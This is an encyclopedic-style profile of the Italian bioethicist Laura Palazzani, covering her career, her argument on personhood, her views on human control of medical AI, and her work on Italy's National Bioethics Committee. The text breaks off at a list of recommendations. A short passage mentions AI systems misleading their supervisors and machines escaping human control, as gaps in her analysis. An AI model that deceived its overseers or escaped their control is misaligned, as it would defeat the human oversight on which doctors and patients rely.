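# Laura Palazzani: philosopher of law and bioethicist at LUMSA University

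## Who is Laura Palazzani, and what is her academic career?

Laura Palazzani is an Italian philosopher of law and bioethicist. She has taught since 2001 at LUMSA, a private Catholic university in Rome, where she is full professor of philosophy of law. She sat for twenty years on Italy's National Bioethics Committee, which advises the government and parliament, and was its vice-president for most of that time. The European Commission, UNESCO and the Vatican have also appointed her to advisory bodies.

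Governments turn to people with this training because medicine and technology keep producing choices that somebody has to permit, forbid or regulate, and scientific knowledge alone does not settle which. In *I comitati di Bioetica a livello internazionale*, Palazzani and Loredana Persampieri, a researcher in her group at LUMSA, write that hardly anyone still wants bioethics to be a space without law. But they note that biolaw lags behind the technology, and that judges often fill the gap where a statute is silent or ambiguous. Even after legislators pass a rule, it may need rewriting when the science or public feeling changes. A philosopher of law can work out what a proposed rule assumes about people and whether the reasons for it are consistent. The Vatican has a related need, since many of the questions about human life on which the Church has a teaching end up in statutes and court cases.

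### Philosophy of law, bioethics and biolaw

Philosophy of law is the study of what law is, what justifies it and how it relates to morality. If a parliament follows the correct procedure to pass a statute that strips a minority of its property, a practicing lawyer asks what the statute requires, while a philosopher of law asks whether correct procedure is enough to make it law and whether a judge has a duty to apply it.

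Bioethics deals with the moral questions that medicine and the life sciences raise. For example, if a conscious patient who depends on a ventilator asks a doctor to switch it off, may the doctor do so, and is it the same as killing? Biolaw (in Palazzani's Italian, *biogiuridica*) deals with the legal questions in the same case, such as whether a statute should give the patient a right to have the ventilator switched off, who has to check that the request is free and informed, and whether a doctor may refuse on grounds of conscience. Answers in the two fields can differ, because someone may think an act is wrong and still think the law should not forbid it. Researchers at Università Cattolica, where Palazzani studied, treat assisted procreation and surrogacy as questions for both fields.

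An ethics advisory committee is a group of experts from different disciplines, usually with different moral views, who study such questions together and advise a government or another institution. Palazzani and Persampieri think these committees are needed because people disagree about science, ethics and law. If everybody shared a single view of them, they would already know where the limits lay.

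### From philosophy to a chair in law

Her own CV, on LUMSA's *Laura Palazzani* page, is the main source for her career. Its Italian and English versions differ on a few dates.

Palazzani took her first degree, in philosophy, at the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan in 1989. In 1991 she was a visiting researcher in biomedical ethics at Georgetown University in Washington. From 1992 to 1996 she worked on a doctorate in bioethics at the Catholic University's faculty of medicine and surgery in Rome. The International Journalism Festival's speaker biography, *Laura Palazzani*, lists both degrees and their cities, without years.

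In 1994, before finishing her doctorate, Palazzani became a researcher in philosophy of law at the law faculty of Tor Vergata, a public university in Rome. The post made her a philosopher of law by profession, though her degrees are in philosophy and bioethics and she lists no law degree. Her first book, on the concept of the person in bioethics and law, came out in 1996, the year her doctorate ended.

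In 1999 she qualified for a full chair through a competition at the University of Catania's law faculty. Italian rules at the time allowed other universities to hire candidates who had qualified this way. LUMSA hired her in 2001 as *straordinario*, the probationary rank for the first years of a full professorship, and in 2004 she became *ordinario*, a tenured full professor. Her CV is the only source for the career steps of 1991, 1994, 1999, 2001 and 2004, though the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy research network, also lists her as full professor of philosophy of law at LUMSA.

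She has since been a visiting senior researcher at King's College London (2014) and a visiting scholar at Boston College (2015). She has also taught at three pontifical universities in Rome, the Gregoriana, Urbaniana and Antonianum, and since 2015 she has taught in an online master's program in bioethics at Anáhuac University in Mexico. In 2021 she became vice-president of the Italian Society for the Philosophy of Law.

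The mayor of Rome gave Palazzani a city award for outstanding women in June 2011. In January 2017, the President of the Republic made her a Commander of the Order of Merit of the Italian Republic on the prime minister's recommendation. In July 2021, an Italian cultural association for bioethics gave her its "Medicine and Frontiers" prize. Her CV is again the only source for these honors.

### Teaching and the research center at LUMSA

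In the 2025/26 academic year, Palazzani had four courses worth a total of 21 credits (a full year of study is 60): Philosophy of Law (nine credits), Biogiuridica (six), the Biolaw Lab (three), and a laboratory on artificial intelligence between ethics and law (three). Her courses the year before included one on AI for international relations students and an introduction to bioethics for psychology students.

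Her teaching on AI predates the laboratory. By early 2021 she was running a seminar series, with sessions announced on surveillance capitalism, the origins of AI and whether machines will always be stupid (LUMSA, 2021). Colleagues and guests gave most of the talks. In the 2021/22 series she gave one on the main lines of the ethical debate about AI, and LUMSA also scheduled a session on the regulation that the European Union was then drafting. Later programs focused more on particular uses of AI. Their topics included informed consent and work (LUMSA, 2024), and democracy and clinical trials (LUMSA, 2025).

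Since 2023 she has directed LUMSA's Center for Research in Bioethics and Digital Transition (CEBIA), which hosts public lectures and the meetings of her funded projects. The 2026 lectures had a single guest, Federico de Montalvo Jääskeläinen, a constitutional lawyer from Comillas University in Madrid and a former chair of Spain's bioethics committee. The program, LUMSA's *Key ethical and legal challenges of emerging technologies* (2026), ran from February to June. It began with science and "antiscience", then turned to the "living constitution", the doctrine that judges should read a constitution in light of changed circumstances. Later sessions were scheduled on neurotechnologies and nudges, and on euthanasia, with Spain's experience as the example. Palazzani was to introduce every session except one. At the last, on 4 June, the center's scientific committee was to discuss a position paper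 on the bioethical issues of the near future.

De Montalvo gave another lecture, *Enhancement and legal challenges* (LUMSA, 2026), on 24 March, which the center organized with Palazzani's Biolaw Lab. Enhancement here means using drugs, genetics or devices to raise the abilities of healthy people. Palazzani had published a book on the subject in 2015.

### Ethics committees in hospitals

Palazzani has been an ethics committee member at Bambino Gesù, the children's hospital in Rome, since 2002. She is vice-chair for clinical trials, where researchers need the committee's approval before they can test a drug on patients. She is also an ordinary member for clinical cases, which involve advising on the care of individual patients, for instance when doctors and parents disagree about whether to go on treating a dying child.

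In 2016, Palazzani became vice-chair of the clinical ethics committee at the Meyer children's hospital in Florence. The Italian version of her CV lists this post among her past positions, ending in 2025, while the English version lists it as current. The Italian entry is probably newer. From 2022 to 2025 she also sat on the national ethics committee for pediatric trials at the Italian Medicines Agency.

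All of this work concerns children. A small child cannot consent to a trial or refuse a treatment, so in almost every case such a committee has to consider who may decide, and on what grounds. Since 2017 she has directed a master's program on the bioethics of mothers and infants, which LUMSA runs with Bambino Gesù.

Her committee work extends to research outside medicine. She has chaired LUMSA's research ethics committee since 2015, and LUMSA's program for its anniversary conference, *L’etica della ricerca nelle scienze umane e sociali* (2025), confirms both the post and the date. She has also served on other ethics committees, including those of a Catholic university in Tirana, the Italian sports medicine federation and the Carabinieri, Italy's military police.

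### Research projects

Palazzani's first funded projects dealt with the precautionary principle (2004 to 2006) and the ethics and law of genetics (2006 to 2012). Under the precautionary principle, a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before scientists have proved it. Since 2017 she has led LUMSA's research unit in three larger projects, all about patients or research participants.

**I-Consent** was a European project on informed consent, the agreement that a volunteer gives to take part in research after learning its risks and possible benefits. In practice, volunteers often just sign a form that is hard to read. The Meningitis Research Foundation's *New EU project works on improving guidelines for Informed Consent* gives a budget of about three million euros and a start date of May 2017. The foundation was one of the seven partners, along with LUMSA, Bambino Gesù and the drug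 company GSK, and a public health foundation in Valencia coordinated the work. According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the partners used three vaccines as test cases: one against human papillomavirus for adolescents, one against meningitis for adults, and one against a respiratory virus for pregnant women.

They concluded that consent should be a two-way conversation that begins at the first contact and lasts until the study ends. Their final report, CORDIS's *Improving the guidelines for Informed Consent, including vulnerable populations*, also recommends that researchers communicate better and write the information together with the people who will read it. They turned this into guidelines, which they tried out on four sets of consent materials. Three were for imaginary trials, in Spain, Britain and Romania, and the fourth was for parents in a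 real trial with young children in Spain.

LUMSA was solely responsible for one task, which concerned volunteers from different cultures and religions. In *New strategies for increasing participation of patients from diverse cultural and religious backgrounds*, Palazzani, Macioce and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature and the opinions of ethics committees, but did not run a trial. The barriers they describe include language, distrust of research and low health literacy (difficulty in understanding medical information). They argue that a translated consent form does not remove these barriers. They recommend involving cultural mediators and, where it helps, the family. They also discuss videos and electronic consent, but warn that some people lack access to the technology and that the data need protection. Their aim in increasing participation is to stop excluding people unfairly, and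 a volunteer who has understood the study remains free to say no.

Three outside readers commented on the draft: the chair and a former chair of UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, and a member of the European Group on Ethics. They were well qualified, but Palazzani belonged to both bodies at the time, so they were also her committee colleagues. Their comments were a different kind of check from anonymous review.

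**MEDICINE+** was an Italian project on AI in medicine. The University of Trento coordinated it under the constitutional lawyer Carlo Casonato, and LUMSA was the other research unit. According to the University of Trento, the researchers wanted a new model of the doctor-patient relationship based on the principle of the "human in the loop", which means that a person must remain able to supervise what the machine does. They wanted to find out what this principle means in a real ward. Concerns included deskilling, where doctors lose abilities they stop exercising once software takes over a task, and opacity, where nobody may be able to explain why a system reached a particular result.

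The main product was to be a set of guidelines for doctors, which the team wanted doctors to help write. In *Intelligenza artificiale e medicina*, Casonato, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) introduce a group of essays on how to do that. Sergio Sulmicelli of Trento proposed a six-stage procedure in which experts prepare drafts, collect and analyze feedback, and incorporate it before a final validation. Margherita Daverio of LUMSA drew on a 2024 OECD survey in which medical associations wanted a say from the first stages of an AI system's design. In her own essay, Palazzani made the ethical case for such guidelines.

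LUMSA's unit consisted of Palazzani, Daverio and the computer scientist Maurizio Naldi. It hosted the first project meeting in February 2024 (LUMSA, *MEDICINE+*, 2024) and a discussion of the guidelines in September 2025 (LUMSA, *Incontri interni del progetto PRIN MEDICINE+*, 2025). Nine people were scheduled to comment at the later meeting, only one of them from a patients' association. The others worked in universities, research institutes and hospitals. The CV gives 2025 as the project's end date, but the team waited to present the guidelines until a closing conference in Trento on 6 February 2026 (University of Trento, *AI, Law and Ethics for an Augmented and Human-Centered Medicine*, 2026). Daverio gave the talk on deskilling and the doctor-patient relationship, and Palazzani chaired the session in which a doctor, a lawyer, an ethicist and others compared their views.

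**STRATEGIC**, which runs from April 2024 to April 2027, is about digital health tools in sub-Saharan Africa, from electronic patient records to software that helps with diagnosis. A growing number of these tools contain AI, according to *Enhancing oversight of digital health technology*, a page from the project's European funder, Global Health EDCTP3. Ethics reviews in the region often do not cover the questions such tools raise, including privacy, biased algorithms and liability for mistakes. The applicants based their funding request on a stronger claim, calling the capacity to deal with these risks "still lacking" in CORDIS's *Co-creating digital health technology design in sub-Saharan Africa*. They planned first to map the existing rules and committees.

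After the mapping, the partners are to study five digital tools in use, design a form of oversight with local people, and train members of African ethics committees and regulators. *STRATEGIC Project* (Palazzani and Persampieri, 2024) lists seven partners. The University of Bonn coordinates the project, and the three African partners are Ghana's public health service and universities in Mozambique and Cameroon. LUMSA receives 88,934 of the 769,496 euros, about 12 percent, and Palazzani again leads a small team, made up of Persampieri and Daverio. Persampieri was to present the unit's main findings in Rome on 19 February 2026, at LUMSA's *Internal meeting of STRATEGIC* (2026). Jacques Simpore, a geneticist from Burkina Faso, was then to lecture on how to govern digital tools in the region's clinical research.

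## What does she argue about persons, law and technology?

In her first book, published in 1996, Palazzani examined who counts as a person in bioethics and law. She argued that every human being does, from conception to death. She has held this view since, and much of her writing on human enhancement and artificial intelligence depends on it.

### The concept of the person

Palazzani holds that every living human being is a person, whatever he or she can do at the time. In Catholic bioethics this view is called personalism. She rejects the distinction many writers in bioethics make between "human being" and "person", which mean the same thing in everyday speech. Under that distinction, some human beings, especially embryos, are not persons.

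Palazzani's *Lo statuto giuridico dell'embrione umano*, an article from shortly after 2000 that refers back to the 1996 book, contains the argument in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Feeling, reasoning and choosing never happen on their own. They are always the activities of some individual.
2. The individual must therefore exist first. Exercising these functions cannot be what brings it into being.
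3. A person is, in the definition of the sixth-century philosopher Boethius, an individual substance of a rational nature. Having that nature is different from using it.
4. From conception, a human embryo is a single living organism that directs its own development, and its nature is human.
5. The embryo is therefore a person already. Its capacities still have to develop, but its nature does not.

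It follows that nobody can be more or less of a person, or become one gradually.

Palazzani argues against those she calls "functionalists", who think a being is a person because of what it can do. She includes the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, and reads him as saying that a person begins when a nervous system makes pleasure and pain possible. Singer's view differs slightly from this. In *Practical Ethics*, the book she cites, he reserves the word "person" for rational and self-aware beings, and holds that the ability to suffer is enough to make a being's interests count. The American philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt required understanding, freedom and a moral sense for personhood. Palazzani objects that newborns and even older children are not persons by such a standard.

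Palazzani argues that the embryo has a right to life and that the duty to respect it has no exceptions. An embryo a few days old has no nervous system. For Singer it has no interests that anyone could harm, and for Engelhardt it is not a person. Palazzani accepts that people with such views may still want to protect it, but only for external reasons, such as sympathy, social caution or the kind of symbolic value a work of art can have. Such reasons can be outweighed when something else seems more important.

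On Singer's and Engelhardt's accounts, a patient who has permanently lost consciousness is no longer a person, because the patient lacks the capacities they require, though the patient's earlier wishes may still matter. Palazzani's article does not describe such a patient, but by her definition the patient is still a person, because a human being remains one even if something temporarily or permanently prevents those capacities from operating. This does not settle how long doctors should continue treatment, because a right to life can rule out killing without requiring every treatment that would prolong life.

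### Objections to the argument

A functionalist can accept the first two steps. Someone who enrolls at a university existed before then but was not yet a student. "Person" could likewise name a stage that a human organism reaches and may later leave. Palazzani answers in the third step that a human being is fundamentally a person, and that being a person is not a stage. She defends this with Aristotle's idea of substance, which is what underlies changing qualities and activities. But a functionalist can agree that something underlies them and still deny that it was a person from the start.

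The objection she discusses at greatest length is to the fourth step. In the first two weeks, an embryo can split into identical twins, and two embryos can fuse into one. Some writers, including the Catholic philosopher Norman Ford, have inferred that no definite human individual exists until that period ends. Palazzani replies that twinning is rare, and that when it happens, one individual gives rise to another instead of dividing into two. The first reply is weak, because the critics rely only on the fact that an early embryo can split, however rarely it does. The second is better, but it implies that one twin is older than the other, and it is hard to say which if the two halves are alike.

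She also addresses Hume's law, the principle that facts alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. Under this principle, even if the embryo is a person in her sense, it does not follow that others must protect it. She answers that nature is more than matter in motion. In her view, living things develop toward an end, their own completion, and human reason can recognize that this end deserves respect. Her conclusion therefore depends on a purposeful view of nature, which many philosophers reject.

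### What law should do when citizens disagree

Palazzani has written textbooks of biolaw since *Introduzione alla biogiuridica* (2002), most recently in 2025. In *Diritto, etica e religione* (2009), she distinguishes law from ethics by their purposes. She describes law as a set of rules that let people live together, and ethics as reflection on values and conduct that aims at the good.

In a 2009 article on John Paul II's encyclical *Evangelium Vitae*, Palazzani examined two theories that come close to saying law should stay out of moral disputes. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy, one theory holds that law only has to guarantee individual autonomy, and the other that law is whatever the majority votes for. The article presents the pope's criticism of such approaches. Palazzani takes a similar position in her article on the embryo. She argues that living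 together has to include everyone, so the law must recognize the rights that people have simply as human beings, and that a majority cannot withhold these rights because they do not come from legislators.

Palazzani thus treats human rights as common ground for a divided society. But in another article, she observes that people agree in practice on human dignity and human rights while disagreeing about what the words mean. For example, a legislator who thinks dignity begins at conception and one who thinks it begins later can both sign the same declaration, then vote for opposite laws on embryos.

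On this subject she does not look for a compromise. She thinks it would be enough to extend to embryos the protection that the law owes every human being. The rules that she derives are strict:

- Doctors may alter the genes of body cells, but not of cells that would pass the change on to later generations.
- They may offer fertility treatment with a couple's own eggs and sperm, if they create no more embryos than they transfer to the womb.
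- Researchers may experiment on a living embryo only for that embryo's own benefit.

When she wrote, Italy had no statute on assisted reproduction. She pointed to a conflict in the 1978 abortion act, which commits the state to protecting human life from its beginning yet permits abortion.

### Gender and care

Palazzani published books on gender in 2008, 2011 and 2012. The first book's title means "Gender identity? From sexual difference to sexual in-difference", and the second's refers to "misunderstandings of equality". As the pun in the first title suggests, she objects that gender theory ends up treating the difference between the sexes as if it did not matter. She thinks the difference matters in family law, for example. The embryo article lists a stable family with two parents of different sex among the rights of the unborn.

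She is more sympathetic to some work that starts from women's experience. In a 2008 article she distinguishes "feminine" from feminist bioethics and discusses the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who described a form of moral thinking centered on care for particular people. Palazzani treats the ethics of care as a new approach alongside utilitarianism and social contract theory.

### From bioethics to technology

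In her 2015 book *Il potenziamento umano*, Palazzani asks whether human enhancement and extending life at any cost are permissible. In 2017 she published *Dalla bio-etica alla tecno-etica* ("From bio-ethics to techno-ethics"). *Innovation in Scientific Research and Emerging Technologies* (2019) covers both fields, from experiments on vulnerable people and collections of biological samples to neuroscience, biometrics and robots. A book on information technology and AI followed in 2020.

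Palazzani brought her earlier argument about persons into her work on AI. In the book chapter *Cosa resta dell'umano nell'epoca della IA* (2023), she asks what remains of the human in the age of AI. Much of the chapter is about transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. She distinguishes a moderate form, which aims to make people more beautiful, increase their stamina and lengthen their lives, from a radical form, which aims to leave the human condition behind.

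Palazzani argues that radical transhumanism relies on functionalism. On this view, only functions matter, so it makes no difference whether a human being or a machine performs them, and the body is just a container that a better one could replace. She considers the complete replacement of human bodies and minds speculative, but thinks the idea needs an answer. She wants to permit technological interventions that leave human identity intact and to avoid irreversible changes.

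### Why a machine is not a person

The same chapter lists what separates machines from people. Machines are not aware of themselves and have no identity that lasts as their features change. They do not reproduce the emotions that shape human decisions. They manipulate symbols by rules without grasping what the symbols mean. In her view, meaning includes lived experience, so a true thinking machine might also have to be alive. Machines also carry out tasks people assign, while human beings set their own tasks and want to know the truth.

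The claims about what AI systems can do are less safe than those about experience. AI capabilities have changed quickly since 2023, and a system that plans its own intermediate tasks already blurs the last contrast. But better performance does not show whether any machine experiences anything.

The list is also hard to reconcile with her case for the embryo, which has no self-awareness, emotions or curiosity either. If an embryo can be a person without these things, lacking them cannot disqualify a machine. To be consistent, she has to say, as her attack on functionalism implies, that a machine has the wrong nature and would not be a person even if it could do everything on the list.

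In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons". In *AI and health*, Palazzani (2021) rejects the idea, arguing that only human beings are moral and legal subjects. She also objects to calling machines "autonomous" and prefers "automatic", because autonomy in its original ethical sense means acting in accordance with values.

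### What she means by human control

In *AI and health*, published in an online law journal from Mimesis, Palazzani mainly calls for "meaningful human control", a phrase she notes came from the debate on weapons. She argues that people must keep control and oversight of what they design, program and use. In medicine, software may collect data, compare cases and advise, but the doctor makes the final decision.

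She thinks AI can be faster, cheaper and more precise than a doctor at some tasks, and can leave doctors more time for patients by taking over routine work. But she fears that doctors who rely on its good advice will pay less attention, lose skills and feel less responsible, and that their relationship with patients will suffer. She thinks human beings should keep making some choices because the ethical issues are so complex. Her examples are priority for surgery, access to intensive care and decisions at the end of life.

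European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. Palazzani points out that this right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented. People may consent because it is convenient, and the human role could then vanish. She therefore wants a specific rule on doctors' control, which developers would have to build into their systems. She would also give patients the right to know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, a question that the European Group on Ethics raised in its 2018 statement on AI.

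### A diagnosis that nobody can explain

Suppose a program compares a patient's scan and records with those of thousands of other people, reports that a spot on the lung is probably cancer, and recommends surgery. The program gives no reasons, and the doctor would have waited. Palazzani discusses this kind of problem without giving a particular case.

In her view the doctor still decides, but she recognizes that a doctor who does not know the grounds for a program's recommendation cannot confirm it, reasonably reject it or explain it to the patient. Mistakes also become harder to notice. For example, if people like the patient were rare in the data the program learned from, it may be less accurate for them, and the doctor will see no sign of this on the screen.

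Her main remedy is to give patients a legal right to an explanation in plain language, "to the extent possible". She acknowledges that some experts consider this unworkable, but wants the law to state it as a goal for developers. Until they reach it, doctor and patient should at least know that the system is opaque, though knowing this is not enough for the doctor to decide whether to operate.

Her requirement that AI products go through controlled clinical trials, as drugs do, helps more. The trials would compare how patients do with the software and how they do with competent doctors working without it. Because software can change after approval, monitoring would have to continue. The ethics committees that review such trials should include computer experts, as the Italian committee's 2020 opinion on AI and medicine also recommended. If a good trial showed that patients do better when doctors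 follow the program, the doctor in the example would have a reason to operate without understanding how the program works.

But it would also be a reason to defer to the machine, and the more often doctors did so, the less their final decision would mean. Palazzani grants that machines may outperform people at some tasks, but she does not discuss what a doctor should do when overruling the machine would probably harm the patient. In that case, her demand for human control conflicts with her demand for evidence.

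She argues that lawmakers should settle in advance who is liable if the operation turns out to be a mistake: the designer, manufacturer, seller, owner or doctor. She speaks of a "shared responsibility" that the patient could invoke directly, but does not say how to divide it.

Her proposal on medical data is more permissive. She argues that asking patients to consent to each study separately obstructs research with AI. Patients could instead consent once for later studies of the same disease, or for any study reviewed by an ethics committee. This gives individuals less control than one might expect from her emphasis on the person. It also differs from the I-Consent project, which described consent as a conversation that lasts until the study ends.

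### Participatory guidelines and the role of law

Palazzani published two articles on regulating AI in 2025. *Etica della regolazione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, listed in her LUMSA bibliography, appeared in an Italian journal of legal philosophy. *For a 'good' governance of AI*, written in English, came out of the MEDICINE+ project. In it, Palazzani (2025) admits that fifty years of bioethics have not produced even minimal agreement on some sensitive questions, and that laws differ from country to country and go out of date. She hopes to do better with AI by starting earlier.

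She recommends that lawmakers take a "prudent approach". For each technology, they should decide what information would show that it is safe enough, rather than wait for complete scientific evidence, which may never come, or allow everything in the meantime. If a technology falls short, they can choose a temporary moratorium or a ban. She does not propose a threshold, which is the hardest part of the decision.

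She warns that doing nothing is also a choice, and can leave technology to experts and the market without legal limits. She approves of the European Union's decision to legislate, and describes its AI Act as a mixture of hard and soft law. The hard law is a set of binding rules against dangerous uses, such as subliminal manipulation or software that infers the emotions of pupils and employees. The soft law is flexible and leaves room for interpretation. Her summary omits the Act's binding duties for "high-risk" systems, which include much medical software.

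Palazzani argues that guidelines should fill the gaps that laws leave and help professionals use AI well. She calls them "participatory" because experts would derive them from ethical principles and fundamental rights and also consult the people who build the systems and those who will live with them, including programmers, doctors, patients and caregivers. The experts would use properly sampled surveys, interviews, focus groups and public consultations. She expects this to make abstract principles easier to apply and people more willing to follow them. The finished guidelines would become part of professional training, and engineers and data scientists would take courses in ethics.

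She wants the discussion to be a gradual search for values that all sides can share, which she calls "convergent pluralism", rather than a bargain between interests. The article does not say what should happen if doctors and patients still disagree at the end, or who then decides. It also matters who takes part, and patients were barely represented on the program of the MEDICINE+ meeting on the guidelines.

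### Risks she leaves out

In these two English articles, Palazzani covers opacity, biased data, loss of privacy, the decline of human skills, unequal access and environmental harm. She mentions that machines could escape human control, but mostly as a reason for keeping people in charge. She does not discuss systems that mislead their supervisors or the use of AI for cyberattacks. Both matter for her proposals, because a doctor's oversight works only if the system's reports about itself are true, and an attacker who altered a diagnostic program after its trial could make the trial's results worthless.

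## What did she do on Italy's National Bioethics Committee?

Palazzani sat on the National Bioethics Committee from 2002 to 2022, which gave her long practice in looking for values that all sides can share. The committee's Catholic and secular members have to agree on a text or explain why they cannot.

### How the committee works

A prime minister's decree created the committee in 1990. The prime minister appoints its members, now for four-year terms. The committee had no basis in statute until December 2025, when parliament included it in the budget law. Its members include philosophers, lawyers, doctors and scientists. Five public bodies, including the national research council and the federation of doctors' associations, also send non-voting delegates.

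No rule reserves seats for a religion. *Il ruolo di mediazione all'interno del Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica* (Casonato and Savarino, 2023) reports that in practice the committee has always had strong Catholic and secular groups, a few Jewish and Protestant members, and nobody from other faiths. Casonato and Savarino, who both served on the committee with Palazzani, think the 2022 appointments greatly weakened the balance between religious and secular members. Casonato, like Palazzani, was not on the new list.

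The government, parliament and other institutions can ask the committee for advice. Recent questions came from the health and justice ministries and from a regional ethics committee in Umbria. Members can also propose subjects.

The committee's *Regolamento interno* (2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure, though the members approved it more than three years after she left. Under these rules, the members decide by majority whether to take up a question. The president sets up a working group and names its coordinators, and any member may join. The coordinators collect written contributions, prepare a draft and report to the full committee for suggestions. The president and vice-presidents then decide whether the draft is ready for a vote. It passes if at least half the members take part and more vote for it than against. Absent members can declare their support or opposition in writing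 afterwards.

A member who disagrees may write a short note, which the committee publishes with the opinion. The 2015 rules, which applied in Palazzani's last years, already allowed this. Casonato and Savarino write that drafters could also set out rival positions in the text itself, as those of "some" members and "others", and name the members. The minutes are closed to the public, so the published votes and notes are the main evidence of what a member thought.

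Palazzani and Persampieri describe such committees as intermediaries between science and technology on one side and society and governments on the other. The members first describe the problem, often with help from outside experts. They then test their reasons against each other, and finally advise. The two authors distinguish mediation from compromise. In mediation, members look for conclusions that their different views share. They may give up parts of their theories, but keep the principles they consider essential. Where they still disagree, they can write a dissent.

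This account explains how someone who thinks the duty to respect embryos has no exceptions could work on the committee for twenty years. It also suggests that mediation would fail where a principle has no exceptions, because there is little to concede. Casonato and Savarino are more pragmatic. Following the American philosopher Dan Brock, they say scholars should argue for what they think is true, while committee members should help find a workable position that as many people as possible can accept. On that view, an opinion Palazzani voted for is weaker evidence of her beliefs than an article she wrote.

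### Her years as vice-president

Palazzani's CV dates her vice-presidency from 2007, while other biographies give 2008. *Il nuovo Comitato nazionale per la Bioetica* (2018), a notice on the Italian Catholic Church's health website, reports that she was appointed vice-president again on 23 March 2018, alongside Riccardo Di Segni, the chief rabbi of Rome. Lorenzo d'Avack, an emeritus professor of philosophy of law, became president. A volume that the committee published under d'Avack gives her title as *vicepresidente vicaria*, or deputising vice-president, and lists a third vice-president, the former health minister Mariapia Garavaglia.

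The date she left is also slightly uncertain. Her English CV gives 2023 as the end of her vice-presidency, but the prime minister named the next committee on 6 December 2022, and the committee's annual report for 2025 does not list her as a member. The CV may give 2023 because the new members first met on 27 January that year.

A deputising vice-president stands in for the president. Under the current rules, the vice-presidents also help to plan meetings and examine drafts, which gives them more influence than ordinary members. The committee's brochure of May 2026 lists more than ninety opinions and replies for the years 2002 to 2022. Some cover subjects that Palazzani also studied, such as the precautionary principle (2004), biometrics (2010) and drugs that improve mental performance (2013). The brochure does not name the drafters, so the list does not show what part she had in them.

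### Assisted suicide

On 18 July 2019 the committee published *Riflessioni bioetiche sul suicidio medicalmente assistito*, which covers the relation between euthanasia and assisted suicide and the state of Italian law. Later that year, the Constitutional Court held in ruling 242/2019 that helping someone to commit suicide is not a crime if the person is on life support, has an incurable illness, finds their suffering unbearable and is able to decide freely. The public health service has to verify these conditions, and an ethics committee has to give its view.

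Palazzani criticized the ruling the next year. *Il suicidio assistito medicalizzato* (Palazzani, 2020) discusses whether there is a right to die and how letting someone die differs from killing. The distinction matters because Italian patients could already refuse life support. If supplying a lethal drug is morally the same as switching off a ventilator, it is hard to justify allowing one and punishing the other. She wrote the article as a scholar, under her own name, and it does not show how she voted in July 2019.

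### Who gets an intensive care bed

In the spring of 2020, hospitals in the worst-hit parts of Italy had more patients with Covid-19 than they could treat. On 8 April, the committee adopted an opinion on how to choose which of them to treat. The opinion's seven coordinators included Palazzani, d'Avack, Casonato and Savarino. It is the first document in the committee's *I documenti del 2020*.

The members decided that doctors should choose patients on clinical grounds, including how urgent and severe a case is, how likely the patient is to recover, and whether the expected benefit justifies the burden of treatment. They said doctors should consider everyone who needs care, including people with other illnesses, and review the waiting lists regularly. They considered it ethically unacceptable to select patients by age, sex, social role, ethnicity, disability, cost or responsibility for their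 own illness.

Age could still count as evidence about a patient's prospects. If a man of eighty and a man of fifty are equally likely to recover, the doctor has no reason to prefer the younger one. But if the older man's age makes him less likely to recover, the younger man may go first. Old people would therefore still miss out more often.

Casonato and Savarino later summarized the criterion as priority for those most likely to recover. The opinion is less clear, because the members also kept the usual priority for urgent cases, and the most urgent patients may be the least likely to survive. Critics called the opinion too cautious because it left questions open, such as whether doctors could choose between two patients with equal chances by counting the years of life each might gain. Casonato and Savarino explain the caution by saying that press campaigns claiming hospitals would turn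 old people away had badly shaken the public, and that the committee had to give a realistic answer that was also reassuring.

The members based their reasoning on the constitution, including the right to health, equality and the "personalist principle" in Article 2, which guarantees the inviolable rights of the individual. A secular member could accept that principle without sharing Palazzani's view of when a person begins, a good example of the overlap she looks for. The members also worried about lawsuits against doctors and nurses and suggested that the state consider limiting their liability for emergency work.

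Palazzani was one of twenty-one members who voted for the opinion, and four more added their support afterwards. Maurizio Mori, a moral philosopher from Turin and the president of a bioethics association, voted against it. In the title of his dissent, he wrote that the recommendations of SIAARTI, the Italian society of intensive care doctors, "point in the right direction". SIAARTI had written in March that hospitals might have to set an age limit for intensive care.

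### The 2020 opinion on AI in medicine

Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte attended a committee meeting on 26 September 2019. He expected AI and robotics to play a growing part in daily life, and asked the members to reflect on the ethics of the government's digital plans as they developed. The members formed a joint group to address the health part of his request with the National Committee for Biosafety, Biotechnology and Life Sciences, another of the prime minister's advisory bodies. Palazzani was one of the group's seven coordinators and edited its text.

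The group heard two experts from inside the committees and two from outside. One outside expert, the Spanish law professor Carlos Romeo Casabona, served with Palazzani on the European Group on Ethics. The other, Alberto Tozzi, worked at Bambino Gesù, where she sits on the ethics committee. Tozzi's hearing was on 29 May 2020, the day of the vote, so it probably had little effect on the text.

All 22 members present voted for *Intelligenza artificiale e medicina: aspetti etici*, and three absent members supported it later. Mori is not listed in either group. The biosafety committee approved it a week later.

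This opinion already contains much of what Palazzani argued in her 2021 article on AI and health, including the rule that doctors make the decisions and software only advises them. The members based the rule on personal contact, which they considered essential to diagnosis and treatment because everyone is ill "in their own way". They thought fears of machines escaping human control were unrealistic at the time, and worried more that doctors would stop paying attention. They compared doctors with airline pilots, who train often on simulators because automation can make them less attentive.

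They also asked what happens when AI performs better than the doctor. They accepted that this was technically possible in some circumstances, and that machines might replace people there in the future. They warned against delegating decisions because, they argued, only a human doctor can offer empathy and real understanding, but they didn't say what a doctor should do when the AI performs better.

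The members also wanted the controlled trials that Palazzani later called for, and would accept only products that perform better than competent doctors. Their demands for evidence and for human control therefore conflict, as hers do, when a program is more accurate than the doctor who checks it. But the members did not mean only accuracy by "better". A program may outline a tumor on a scan no more accurately than a radiologist but do it much faster and without getting tired, and then it makes sense for the radiologist to check the result.

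One of their warnings was that a company seeking profit could design a system to change the values that count as normal in a blood test, so that more people appear to need a drug. It could also favor one class of drugs over another, or expensive equipment over cheap. A doctor who cannot see how the system works would have trouble noticing this, which is a good reason for independent trials.

On consent, the members wanted doctors to tell patients whether a diagnosis or treatment comes only from a machine, and how far a human supervises it. They admitted that patients may agree because they trust the doctor, not because they understand the technology. They did not settle how liability should be divided, and Palazzani later left that question open too.

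They ended with seven recommendations:

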